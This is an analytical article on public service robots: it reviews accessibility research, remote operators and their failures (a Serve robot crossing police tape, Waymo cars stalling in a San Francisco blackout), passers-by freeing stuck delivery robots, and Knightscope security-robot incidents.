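In *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* (2024), Han, Li and colleagues interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities about what they wanted from such robots. The team, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, also interviewed eight robotics practitioners, half from industry and half from universities, then paired people from the two groups in four design workshops. The interviews and workshops took place by video call. The participants with disabilities reacted to pictures and clips of robots, and some had never encountered one,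 so the study records their expectations and fears more than their experiences.

All 15 described curb ramps as irreplaceable and worried that robots would make them scarcer. Three pointed out that a robot that stops to let them pass may stop right in their wheelchair's path. Steering around it takes time and effort in a manual chair. Designers tend to treat stopping as considerate, but it can cause this problem even when the robot has detected the person correctly.

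They mainly wanted a way to communicate with the robot. Nine wanted it to announce when it was turning, changing speed or approaching them. Others wanted to use a voice command or a button to make it move, or to contact its operator directly. Two noted that an operator might not be available, and suggested that the robot should then tell bystanders how to switch it off and move it aside. The Miami courier did contact the operator, but the train arrived before the robot was moved.

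The practitioners proposed that robots plan a new route when they detect someone approaching a curb ramp, keep to one side of the sidewalk, and stay a set distance from people. They also proposed limiting how many robots may use a street at once. The ramp rule would have helped Ackerman directly, and keeping to one side would have given Chaney a predictable gap.

Limiting the number of robots fits the participants' reactions. Fourteen of the 15 reacted badly to a picture of several robots together, and two said they would hesitate even if there were space between the robots. ABC7 reported that the Coco robots that crowded a Chicago sidewalk in August 2026 had all rerouted at once. Robots with the same software and map tend to choose the same detour, so they can fill a sidewalk even when each one plans sensibly. A central dispatcher could stagger their departures, which no single robot can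 do alone.

The industry practitioners gave reasons why such features come late. One said their company ranked tasks by impact and effort, and a feature for a small group scores poorly when impact means the number of people affected. Another said startups could run out of money before building a first robot if they did the compliance work properly. Starship's remapping after Pittsburgh and Serve's promised improvements after West Hollywood fit this pattern, since both followed complaints.

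Companies have since adopted parts of the list, mostly as commitments or trials. Serve Robotics says its robots are designed to slow down, yield or find another route when space is tight, and that it works with disability advocates. Yielding failed in West Hollywood, so the commitment means little without tests involving scooters and wheelchairs. In Serve's *The Americans With Disabilities Act (ADA) Is For Everyone*, an employee describes testing additional sounds and lights. Chaney also asked Serve to create an accessibility council on how its robots interact with people who have mobility disabilities, according to Disability Scoop.

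The closest thing to the voice control that participants wanted is Maggie, a talking robot that Serve Robotics (2026) announced in April after a live demonstration. Holding a conversation at a trade event does not show that a robot will reliably clear a ramp when a stranger asks. The company credited a mobile carrier's network for Maggie's ability to respond, but a request to move should work without a connection, because a robot blocking a ramp may have lost its network.

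## Asking remote staff: a Los Angeles police cordon and a San Francisco power cut

Delivery companies employ office staff who can see through a robot's cameras and either answer its questions or drive it themselves. This works only if someone learns of the problem, is free to deal with it and makes the right choice. In Miami, a courier had to call about the problem. In Los Angeles in 2022, an operator was already in control but made the wrong choice, and in San Francisco in 2025, too many vehicles needed an answer at once.

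### From the request to the answer

Some robots call for help because of where they are. In 2022, Serve required an operator to assist its robots at every intersection, according to TechCrunch's *This robot crossed a line it shouldn’t have because humans told it* (2022). An operator also took over if a robot couldn't get around an obstacle within 30 seconds. With the intersection rule, an operator can catch mistakes a robot makes while confident, which the timer usually wouldn't flag, but the rule takes up the operator's time even when the crossing is empty.

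The operator mostly sees video. Serve Robotics streams it to its supervisors over mobile networks, and Coco's pilots watch camera and sensor feeds, according to Buntz (2025) in *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery*. Operators often join partway through an event. Coco's software switches them between orders and between countries, chief executive Zach Rash said in an interview with Asplund, in *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*. An operator may have to make sense of a street corner in Chicago moments after viewing a feed from Helsinki.

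The video also arrives late. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports average one-way delays of 100 to at least 300 milliseconds among American developers of autonomous road vehicles, with a worst case of 500 at one company. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a robot covers 0.7 meters at 5 mph and 1.7 meters at 13 mph, the top road speed of Coco's newest model, and the operator's command still has to travel back. For remote assistance, this delay matters less than the time a person takes to become available and understand the scene.

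Companies give their remote staff different powers over the vehicles and robots. The robotaxi company Waymo says its assistants advise the car but never steer it. Only a separate team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Serve designs its robots to override a supervisor's command and stop if the command risks a collision.

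All seven companies that Markey's office questioned said their software would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Software can reject advice that conflicts with what it has detected, but it has much less basis for doing so when it requested the advice because it was uncertain.

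A vehicle should ideally be out of the way while it waits. Several of the companies said that if their cars can't reach an assistant in time, they seek a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling off the road. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, which a human driver would not do, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4. At Level 3, a person has to be ready to take over.

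### Who drives a Starship, Serve or Coco robot

Starship relies mainly on remote assistance. Fortune (2016) reported that it planned to have one operator for every 100 robots. The company started with two or three people monitoring each robot, and by 2022 one person could oversee "tens of robots", according to Starship's *Robots rolling around the community* (2022). A robot that needs help sends an alert, and an assistant confirms the robot's decision or helps it.

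Starship's *Leading the world in autonomous delivery* uses the figure "99% autonomous" without saying what the percentage measures. If it measures time, each robot needs 36 seconds of help an hour, and 100 robots would keep one operator continuously busy. If it measures distance, robots could need help for much more than 1 percent of the time, because a robot covers no distance while it waits for an answer.

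Serve's robots mostly drive themselves, but supervisors can assist them at crossings. In its annual report for 2025, Serve Robotics said that one supervisor can oversee several deliveries at once, but didn't give a number. The company described human support as valuable "especially when it comes to high consequence safety-critical decisions". It also warned that robots relying primarily on human oversight can't reach the highest levels of safety, because people make errors. Both statements can be true if software prevents collisions while people decide whether to cross, but people would then still make many of the hardest decisions.

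In 2025, Coco's pilots still took control at busy intersections and construction zones. Rash told Asplund that he wanted to give each operator ten robots at a time as interventions became rarer, but that Coco would always need some operators. A month after Coco Robotics (2026) announced its shift to "full autonomy", an operator chose the route that took a Coco robot into a Chicago bus shelter, so people were still making some decisions for the fleet.

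None of these company documents gives the number of requests per hour, which would show how much the robots depend on people. The road vehicle companies all refused to give Markey's office the same figure.

### Police tape in Los Angeles

On the morning of September 13, 2022, a Serve robot came to police tape near Hollywood High School, where officers were responding to a suspected shooting. Someone lifted the tape, and the robot rolled through the scene past a group of officers. William Gude, who runs a police watchdog account, filmed it.

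Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, told TechCrunch that a human operator had made the decision. The operator had taken over as the robot approached the intersection, as company policy required, and paused at the tape. When bystanders lifted the tape and apparently waved the robot through, the operator drove it on.

Gude remembered less of a pause. According to Gizmodo's *Food Delivery Robot Crashed a Crime Scene*, he said the robot kept trying to get around the tape until a cameraman lifted it. Serve said the operator was already in control by then, so the accounts differ on how careful the operator was, but not on who made the decision. Serve had a reason to clear its software of blame, but its intersection policy makes its explanation plausible.

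Kashani also said that "the robot did the right thing; it stopped". That doesn't fit well with his account that an operator had already taken over and paused the robot. The software may have stopped at the corner for a routine handover, as it would have done without any tape. The case therefore doesn't show that the robot recognized a police cordon or registered any uncertainty about it.

The operator needed to know who was lifting the tape and whether that person had the authority to let anyone through. A police officer might have had that authority, but a cameraman did not. If the video didn't make this clear, passing the decision to a person brought in human judgment but didn't supply the missing information. An officer beside the robot could have answered the question immediately.

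Even without knowing any of this, the operator could have avoided the mistake by following standard procedure. Serve told Gizmodo that the procedure was to reroute and never cross barrier tape, but that the operator "believed they were being waved through", which made an exception look reasonable. Automatic braking would not have helped, because once the tape was lifted there was nothing to hit.

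Serve said it would make sure staff followed the procedure, and it began work on new protocols for operators and software. Kashani said these would include training and a rule for when someone waves a robot through a barricade. He also suggested getting live incident reports from the police, so that robots could avoid those areas, and having the software detect officers and remind operators of the law. The live reports would help most, because they contain information that neither the robot nor its operator can get from the camera.

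Kashani concluded that people make many mistakes and that Serve needed to rely more on AI. One incident is weak evidence for that, especially since Kashani sells autonomous robots, but there is other evidence of operator error. On July 23, 2026, a remotely driven taxi and another car collided at an intersection in Tallinn, injuring no one. The operator, about 15 kilometers away, had stopped at a red light and then proceeded, according to police. Other traffic hid the taxi from a vehicle in the bus lane. The taxi company, Bliq, said its systems had worked normally and blamed human error, IntelliNews reported.

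Estonian regulators require a safety driver in each of these taxis, so someone on board should have been able to brake. Drivers inside their cars also make mistakes when their view is blocked, so distance may not have caused the error. But the crash shows that a working video link and a person at the controls are not enough to make a junction safe. How often operators prevent crashes is unknown.

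### Robotaxis at dark traffic signals

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo robotaxis stalled in the streets. Robotaxis pose different dangers from sidewalk robots, but the incident shows what happens when a fleet sends more requests than its remote staff can answer.

There appears to be no public record of a comparable overload of a delivery fleet. The closest evidence is Rash's warning to Asplund that if one of an operator's ten robots stalled and that added five minutes to the other orders, the service would be unusable.

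Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted this check out of caution during its early deployment, and that the check had worked in smaller outages. On the day of the San Francisco power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog.

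According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. The number of requests began to rise well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The sun had set just before 5, so darkness may have made the unlit signals harder to recognize, though Waymo didn't give this as a reason.

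Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96 percent ended when the car drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the car in the other cases, about 60 in all. Waymo cautioned that the total includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates how many cars were waiting at dark signals. The company had refused to provide the number at a hearing three weeks earlier, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

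*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a transit vehicle for 41. City staff recorded moving at least four cars themselves, while Waymo knew of two. The agency thinks its figures are too low, because its staff were busy with the emergency.

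Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. A suspension stops new rides but doesn't clear cars already blocking a street.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders to get the cars moved. They made 31 calls lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo said at a later city hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed hotline answers. The same surge had stranded the cars, so this was a common-cause failure.

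Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also affected cellular networks. Lost connections could therefore have contributed, but Waymo's explanation mentions only the volume of requests.

### How a queue can stop a fleet

An illustration with invented figures shows how many operators a large fleet needs. Suppose 1,000 robots each ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute. The average number of busy operators is

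1,000 × 0.5 × 1/60 ≈ 8.

If a disruption raises the rate to six requests an hour per robot, the number is

1,000 × 6 × 1/60 = 100.

Even on the ordinary day, eight operators would not be enough, because requests sometimes arrive together. The standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and vary widely in length, gives an average wait of 68 seconds with nine operators, 18 seconds with ten and 3 seconds with twelve. Cutting the staff from twelve to nine would save a quarter of the wages but make the robots' average wait more than twenty times as long.

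Suppose the disruption comes while twelve operators are on duty. Together they can answer 12 requests a minute. A moving robot asks once every ten minutes, so 120 moving robots keep all the operators busy. The number of moving robots settles at about 120, while nearly 870 others wait in the queue for over an hour each. More than 800 of those would stop within the first half hour.

Coco's goal of ten robots per operator would supply 100 operators for such a fleet. On an ordinary day, more than 90 of them would have no request to answer, which is a strong reason to cut their number. Sharing operators between cities is cheaper, because a storm in Chicago doesn't produce requests in Helsinki, but the person answering may not know the local rules. About half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas and need only a driver's license from where they work, which Markey's office criticized as a safety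 risk.

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). If it had the same number during the outage, and each of the 7,000 crossings prompted a one-minute request, requests spread evenly from noon to 5:55 p.m. would have kept 20 of them busy. If half the requests had come in a single hour, they would have kept 58 busy during that hour. The same staff also had to answer cars in other cities.

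A sharp peak could therefore explain the backlog, but poor handling of the queue may have made it worse. Smith suggested this soon after the outage, noting that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free particular cars first. A system that treats every request as a separate problem would not identify which cars to free first.

It would also answer the same question hundreds of times. On an ordinary day, a car that detects a dark signal has good reason to doubt itself. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1 signal in 10,000 is dark, that the car recognizes 99 percent of dark signals, and that it mistakes 1 lit signal in 1,000 for a dark one. The odds that the signal really is dark are

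(1 / 9,999) × (0.99 / 0.001) ≈ 0.1,

or a probability of about 9 percent. Asking a person makes sense. In a district where 90 percent of the signals have lost power, the same reading gives

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.99 / 0.001) ≈ 8,900,

or a probability of 99.99 percent. One message about the power cut would have made most of the requests unnecessary.

Waymo has since made roughly this change. It told the commission that it can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars information about the outage and reduces their requests. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. Both changes address power cuts. In an earthquake or during many street closures, the cars would send staff other kinds of questions, and cars that wait indefinitely for an answer could block the streets again.

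A more general remedy would be to send every vehicle the expected waiting time, so that a robot facing a ten-minute queue could wait somewhere harmless before the crossing, or turn back. This would suit delivery robots, which can usually find a safe place to wait more easily than a car can. It would be especially useful to Serve, because a power cut could make many of its robots need a supervisor at crossings at the same time.

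### People who follow the robots on foot

Remote staff are only part of the labor behind a delivery fleet. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) studied delivery robots in two districts of Seoul, a business center and a testing ground for city technology. They spent over 120 hours in two weeks walking alongside the robots and watching them. They also interviewed the robots' field operators, owners and staff at 15 businesses, and more than 30 people who regularly shared the streets with the robots, such as couriers and sanitation workers.

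The robots appeared to travel alone, but field operators followed them with smartphones and controllers, adjusting their routes and speed and fixing faults. The operators wore casual clothes to blend in and hid in nearby buildings while customers collected their orders, coming out only if someone had trouble. In the mornings, they drove the robots manually to their waiting spots. Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy" because the robots' apparent independence depended on workers whom customers weren't supposed to notice.

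Shop staff also had to carry orders outside, load the robots and watch a separate app that kept beeping if they were slow. When an order didn't fit in one robot, they called another through the app's "SOS" function and split the order. A human courier would have come in, picked up the food and found a way to carry it.

Cheon and Shin didn't measure working time, so their study can't show how much labor each delivery needed. Both districts were government-backed test sites, where companies may use more staff than in ordinary service. A building manager said he took a young man walking behind a robot as a sign of a test day, which suggests some robots traveled without an escort.

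Still, the findings are a reason to ask what a company counts when it reports autonomy. An escort can free a stuck robot before it requests remote help, so a low number of remote interventions doesn't prove that the robots worked without human help. Serve Robotics had 380 employees at the end of 2025, about half of them in operations, but its filing doesn't separate remote supervisors from the people who repair and retrieve robots.

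Some of the people who helped the robots in Seoul were not employed by any company. Street workers moved their carts aside when they knew the robots were due. A shopkeeper told Cheon and Shin that a parked bicycle sometimes blocked a robot's path, and that the robot then waited until someone moved the bicycle.

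## Asking passers-by: delivery robots stuck in snow

In late 2021, snow stranded many of Starship's delivery robots in Tallinn. A video of several standing still together circulated as a robot traffic jam, the world's first according to Global Estonian's headline, *Maailma esimene pakirobotite ummik tuvastati Eestis*. A robot can detect that it is stuck fairly easily, because its wheel encoders count turns while its camera view stays the same. Getting out is harder, because a remote operator can only spin the same wheels and company staff may be far away. Someone walking past can often free the robot with one foot.

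### Five acts of help in Tallinn

Anna Dobrosovestnova, a researcher at TU Wien, decided to study the robots after seeing the videos. She published the results in *With a Little Help of Humans* (Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss, 2022) and more fully in her dissertation, *Inconsequential Encounters* (Dobrosovestnova, 2025). She watched robots and passers-by for one to two hours a day on four days in December 2021, mostly near a supermarket with a fleet of about ten robots. She also ordered three deliveries and walked behind the robots, and collected 194 social media posts from that autumn and early winter.

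Dobrosovestnova saw five acts of help. In three of them, passers-by used a foot to clear snow from in front of a robot or gave the robot a gentle push. Someone else lifted an electric scooter out of a robot's way, and another person pressed the button at a crossing. That is one act for every 50 to 100 minutes she watched, but this rate is a poor guide to a stuck robot's chances of getting help, because she didn't count the robots that nobody helped. She has since criticized her own method because she worked alone without a set protocol and inevitably missed things while taking notes.

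In the posts, people described freeing robots, including one that had asked for help in a synthesized voice. People who help are probably more likely to post about it than people who walk past. Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn* reports that police came across a robot that no driver or pedestrian had helped, and that it worked itself free just as an officer got out of the patrol car. So some robots that look stranded don't need help, and some that were helped might have freed themselves.

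Some people objected to helping at all. One commenter called it "crowd-sourced free labor", and another thought developers needed to see the failures to fix them. Dobrosovestnova thinks the help can plausibly be called work, since it contributes, however slightly, to a company's income. But she thinks that description is incomplete, because people also help out of care for the robot or for others in their community. She is more critical of companies that design robots to look needy or make helping into a game, which she considers a form of manipulation.

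Each push takes little effort, but the total can be large. If 1,000 robots each needed two one-minute pushes a day (invented figures), passers-by would give the company about 33 hours of labor a day, or four full shifts. The company would save even more staff time, because its employees would have to travel to each robot. That saving reduces its incentive to fit better wheels or keep the robots indoors when it snows, although Dobrosovestnova notes that Starship's developers try to reduce their dependence on such help.

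### Help and abuse in Pittsburgh

For *Sharing the Sidewalk*, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) observed a city pilot of Kiwibot delivery robots in Pittsburgh between June and December 2021, watching for 25 hours over 16 sessions and interviewing eight pedestrians. The 34-pound (about 15-kilogram) robots stayed in during heavy rain and snow, but they got stuck on cracks, grates and equipment. Residents placed only nine orders and Kiwibot simulated 1,400 more, so nearly everyone who helped a robot was helping an empty one, though people on the street couldn't tell the difference.

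One woman studied a robot whose front wheel had dropped off the edge of the sidewalk, spoke to it softly, lifted it out and patted it. Another robot came to a vacuum hose that ran from a shop to a van. It stopped a foot short, turned around, rolled away, then came back and did the same again. It detected the hose each time but didn't change its response after repeated failures. A woman watching from the shop laughed and told the observer she thought it was stuck, but she didn't help. The same day, a construction worker lifted the hose so a robot could pass under it.

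Late in the pilot, a robot that fell into a grate sounded a siren and displayed "HELP ME" on its screen. A woman who was on the phone walked straight over, read the screen and nudged the robot out with her foot. Weinberg and colleagues think that the written message encouraged people to help, while a siren alone could seem like a warning to keep away. Their explanation is plausible but rests on very few episodes. They also report that many people passed stuck robots without helping, but do not give the number who passed or the number who helped.

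The pilot also recorded 17 incidents involving outsiders. Seven people kicked a robot, and three flipped one or threw it into a dumpster. There were three cases of vandalism, such as graffiti, and two collisions, one with a vehicle and one with a seated café customer. The paper doesn't account for the other two incidents. The researchers saw no collisions in their 25 hours of observation, so a short observation can easily miss rare events.

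### Making way without being asked

People also help robots by getting out of their way. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, filmed six hours of two cleaning robot systems at a large European airport. They analyze short episodes moment by moment, which shows how trouble develops but not how often. In one recurring problem, a robot stops suddenly and a passenger stops too, unable to tell whether it is giving way. Others may then get stuck, each unsure whether to go or wait.

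Brown and colleagues report that previous studies of delivery robots repeatedly found people doing "accommodation work", such as clearing space for a robot or adjusting their own path to suit it. The airport's cleaners also did extra work, sweeping under benches, where the robots couldn't reach, and sometimes cleaning a floor again after a robot had finished.

In Seoul, people consistently gave way to delivery robots, which rarely moved aside first (Cheon and Shin, 2025, *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*). The robots sounded a car horn or played a polite recorded request to pass. In the crowded business district, people walked fast and seldom looked down, so they often dodged the knee-high robots at the last moment. On the Arizona campus, by contrast, the robots made most of the complete stops. A company's programming may therefore affect who gives way as much as the crowd does.

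Making way for a robot can also create a risk for someone else. In Pittsburgh, a woman's two dogs were barking at a robot, so she stepped into the street to keep them away from it, and a cyclist had to swerve around her. An incident report would probably not mention this, because nothing touched the robot.

### Testing ways to ask

A robot that needs a passer-by to do more than step aside has to get their attention and explain the problem. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch, 2024) compared three ways of doing this in virtual reality. Each of the 24 participants met a delivery robot whose path they were blocking, one that couldn't press a crossing button, and one that was stuck and needed a push. The robot asked for help aloud, showed a sad face or projected a game onto the ground. In the game for the stuck robot, participants pushed it toward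 projected ghosts, as in Pac-Man.

Every participant experienced all nine combinations, for a total of 216 requests, or 72 for each way of asking. Participants rated their mood and willingness to help after each encounter, and the request and the robot after each set of three.

| Measure | Spoken request | Sad face | Projected game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Clarity | Highest | Lower | Lower |
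| Politeness | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| Willingness to help | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| Robot's competence | Middle | Lowest | Highest |

Sixteen participants described the spoken requests as rude or impolite, even though each began with "please". Overall, willingness to help differed by a statistically significant amount only between the game and speech. When Yu and colleagues analyzed the three situations separately, willingness differed significantly only for the stuck robot, which took the most effort to help. Mood did not differ significantly between the three ways of asking. The sad face won sympathy but made the robot seem less capable, and three participants felt manipulated by it.

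The game may have worked better partly because it responded to what participants did. The robot never thanked anyone, which several participants disliked after the spoken and sad-face requests. A projected game would be hard to see in daylight, and it could draw a crowd or distract people near traffic. A short spoken request followed by a thank-you would be much easier to build and is worth testing separately.

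Participants helped in 209 of the 216 encounters, or 97 percent. But they had volunteered for an experiment, were not on their way somewhere else, and were pushing a weightless virtual robot. The result is better evidence of how people like to be asked for help than of how many would stop on a street.

### Twenty-nine helpers on a Sydney campus

Three of the same researchers later worked with a larger team on a field test at the University of Sydney (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Peek into the 'White-Box'*). They built a robot that looked like an ordinary delivery model and drove it up to a puddle full of leaves, where it stopped as if its software couldn't interpret the reflections. Two lenses flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture with the puddle highlighted, a description of the problem and a request for help. The robot's uncertainty was staged, with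 two researchers secretly controlling everything, but the passers-by didn't know about the experiment.

In 15.5 hours, individuals or groups helped 29 times. The last column of the table below uses the team's traffic estimates, which are based on 15 minutes of video per site.

| Site | People passing per minute | Hours | Acts of help | Acts per hour | People passing per act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
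| Sidewalk | 7.3 | 6.5 | 14 | 2.2 | About 200 |
| Main path | 28.2 | 5.5 | 10 | 1.8 | About 930 |
| Courtyard | 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 1.4 | 210 |

The robot got help about once for every 455 people who passed. The rate for a waiting robot would be somewhat higher, because the hours counted include interviews and time spent resetting the robot. The main path had about four times as many people as the sidewalk but brought no more help per hour, probably because most people on it were hurrying somewhere. The team added a waving flag and later a beep, but neither clearly increased the number of helpers.

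Yu and colleagues interviewed 21 people who noticed the robot and left. Nine hadn't realized it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine knew it needed help but didn't act, mostly because they saw it as someone else's property or felt unqualified. A sign giving permission to touch the robot might persuade some of this last group to help.

The team emphasizes that few people dropped out once they had looked through the lenses, and contrasts this with an earlier robot that asked for directions aloud and got them in 36 of about 100 encounters. The comparison is weak because the team defined an interaction as someone engaging with the robot to assist it, so a person who looked and walked away might not have been counted.

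Ten of the 24 helpers interviewed said the encounter had increased their trust in the robot, and only one said it had decreased. Some believed they were teaching the robot, but no software was learning from their help.

### When a stranger can help

Passers-by can help most when the robot is light, the problem is visible and the fix takes a few seconds. A Kiwibot stuck in a crack meets all three conditions, but a 420-pound patrol robot is too heavy.

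Even a light robot depends on who comes along. If one person passes every two minutes and 1 in 200 helps, the average wait is

2 × 200 = 400 minutes,

or nearly seven hours. A robot spinning its wheels in snow is easier to understand than one stopped at a puddle, so perhaps 1 person in 10 would help. That would cut the wait to 20 minutes, but on an empty street at night it could still last until morning. A robot should therefore alert the company's staff when it first asks passers-by, and cancel the alert if someone frees it.

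Some passers-by can't help a stuck robot. A wheelchair user may be unable to push a robot out of the way, like the one that blocked a curb ramp in Pittsburgh in 2019. A blind pedestrian can't read a screen, and someone wearing headphones may not hear a spoken request. On a road or a railroad track, the robot shouldn't ask passers-by for help, because the request could draw them into danger. It should contact staff instead and, if necessary, warn people to stay back.

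Strangers are also better at moving a robot than at telling it what is safe or permitted. After a push, the robot can check whether its wheels grip again, but it has no similar check on advice. In Sydney, most helpers told the robot to go ahead, which was correct because the researchers had chosen a harmless puddle. Yu and colleagues cite the robot that crossed police tape in Los Angeles as a reason to involve bystanders, but bystanders had lifted that tape and apparently waved the robot through. They do acknowledge that bystanders' help can be unreliable and needs oversight. At a minimum, the robot should keep its collision avoidance running whatever a stranger says, and refer questions of permission to staff.

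Anyone who can easily lift a robot out of a crack can also easily throw it into a dumpster. When a robot asks for help, everyone nearby, including people who might damage it, learns that it can't leave. A company could limit this risk by having the robot ask only after someone has come close, but then fewer people would notice that it needed help.

### Help that no log records

A passer-by, like the escorts in Seoul, may free a robot before it contacts an operator, and the company may then count the trip as fully autonomous. Suppose robots get stuck on 10 of every 100 trips, strangers free six of them, and staff deal with the other four. The company would record 96 percent of trips as needing no help, when the true figure is 90 percent. If the same robots moved to a district where nobody stopped to help, staff would have to intervene on ten of every 100 trips instead of four.

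This matters when a company uses its record in one place to plan for another. Starship's robots have worked for years in Tallinn and on campuses, where many people are fond of them. The company's figure of 99 percent autonomy doesn't show how much of that record depends on help from passers-by.

Robots could record much of this help themselves. If a robot's wheels have been slipping and it suddenly moves in a way its motors didn't cause, someone has probably pushed it. Its cameras might also show a person bending down beside it. The software could log these events as "freed by hand", separately from unaided trips and trips with remote assistance. It would still miss people who move a scooter before the robot arrives or step into the street to let it pass.

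## Security robots: three Knightscope incidents

Knightscope's K5 patrol robot is too heavy for a passer-by to nudge free, unlike a stuck delivery robot, and part of its job is to get help for people. In 2016 a K5 collided with a toddler, and in 2017 one rolled into a fountain. In 2019 a woman pressed a K5's alert button, but no police came. Knightscope explained the collision and the fountain accident from its own sensor data, and there appears to be no independent investigation of either.

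### A toddler at Stanford Shopping Center

In July 2016, a K5 collided with 16-month-old Harwin Cheng at a mall in Palo Alto, California. Knightscope dates the collision to the afternoon of July 7, but The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* (2016) gives July 8. Harwin's mother, Tiffany Teng, told a local television station that the robot "hit my son's head", that he fell face down, and that the robot kept moving forward. *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Farber, 2016) reports that she said it ran over his right foot, which swelled but did not break.

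*K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016) reproduces a statement in which Knightscope describes a different sequence of events. According to the company, the child ran toward the robot, which veered left to avoid him. He then ran backwards into its front quarter, the robot stopped, and he fell. The company also said that the sensors "registered no vibration alert" and that the motors did not fault as they would have if the robot had met an obstacle.

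The company gave a slightly different version in KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*, saying the robot had already stopped when the child looked back at his parents and ran into it. If the robot was stationary, it couldn't have knocked him down, although he could still have fallen against it.

The lack of a vibration alert doesn't rule out that a wheel rolled over the child's foot. By Knightscope's own account, the child ran directly into the robot without triggering an alert, so the sensor could have missed the foot too. The motor reading is also inconclusive. A patrol robot has to cross door thresholds and gaps in paving without faulting, and a toddler's foot is only a few centimeters high, so the robot might roll over one without faulting.

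Both sides agree that the child and the robot collided and that the child fell. They disagree about whether the robot ran into him or he ran into it, and about what the robot did next. Knightscope said the robot resumed patrolling once his guardians had picked him up and the path was clear. Teng may have seen that restart and remembered it and the collision as one continuous movement, but this would not explain the injured foot. The wheel encoder log would show whether the wheels turned while he was on the ground.

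Even in Knightscope's version, the restart is a concern. The company says the robot made a protective stop and then drove on when its path looked clear, but does not mention anyone checking the scene first. A robot that has just touched a child should not move again until a person has checked the scene.

Teng also said a security guard had told her the same robot hurt another child days earlier. Knightscope said its K5s had driven over 25,000 miles "without any reported incidents". Both could be true if nobody reported the earlier injury, though the guard's remark is second-hand. Even if there were no incidents over that distance, the underlying rate could still be as high as one per 8,000 miles. After the collision, the mall docked its robots and Knightscope apologized for what it called a "freakish accident".

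### How a robot can miss a small child

Knightscope said the K5 could sense its surroundings from less than an inch away to over 300 feet. That describes distances, not directions, and a robot can have blind spots close to its body. Suppose, with an invented layout, that a camera sits 1.2 meters up and its view extends 30 degrees below horizontal. A 16-month-old is about 80 centimeters tall, so the top of his head drops out of the picture at

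(1.2 − 0.8) / tan 30° ≈ 0.7 meters.

The child's feet drop out of view at 2.1 meters. A laser that scans horizontally one meter above the ground passes over him at any distance. Low sonar sensors can cover the gap, but each measures little more than distance, which isn't enough to tell a child from a trash can.

The robot also has very little time to react. Knightscope gave the K5's typical speed as about 1 mph, or 0.45 meters per second. If a toddler runs toward it at 1.5 meters per second, the two close a one-meter gap in about half a second. Software that takes 0.3 seconds to detect the child, choose a response and brake uses more than half of that time.

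Many planners predict where a person will go by extending their recent speed and direction. That works well for an adult crossing a mall, but it fails when a toddler turns around. If Knightscope's account is right, the robot may have steered away from where the child was heading just before he reversed into its new path. The robot would then have acted on a confident but wrong prediction of his movement, even if every sensor detected him.

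A more cautious robot would stop whenever it detected someone child-sized within a few meters and wait until the child had moved well away. In a busy mall it might stand still for much of the afternoon, but delays do little harm on a routine patrol.

Low speed gives some protection in a collision. At 1 mph, the 300-pound K5 of 2016 had about 14 joules of kinetic energy, roughly a sixth of what a 35-kilogram delivery robot has at 5 mph. But slowing down doesn't reduce the load on a foot under a wheel, which depends on the robot's weight. If one wheel carried a third of that weight, it would press down with the weight of 45 kilograms. A skirt close to the ground, to keep feet away from the wheels, would reduce the risk of this injury more than driving slowly would.

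### A fountain in Washington

On July 17, 2017, a K5 named Steve went down a set of steps into a fountain at Washington Harbour, an office and retail complex, according to a New York Times summary posted by Kirkpatrick (2017) in *Security company is replacing a mall robot that fell into a fountain*. A spokesperson for the property manager told Vice that the robot was part of a pilot program.

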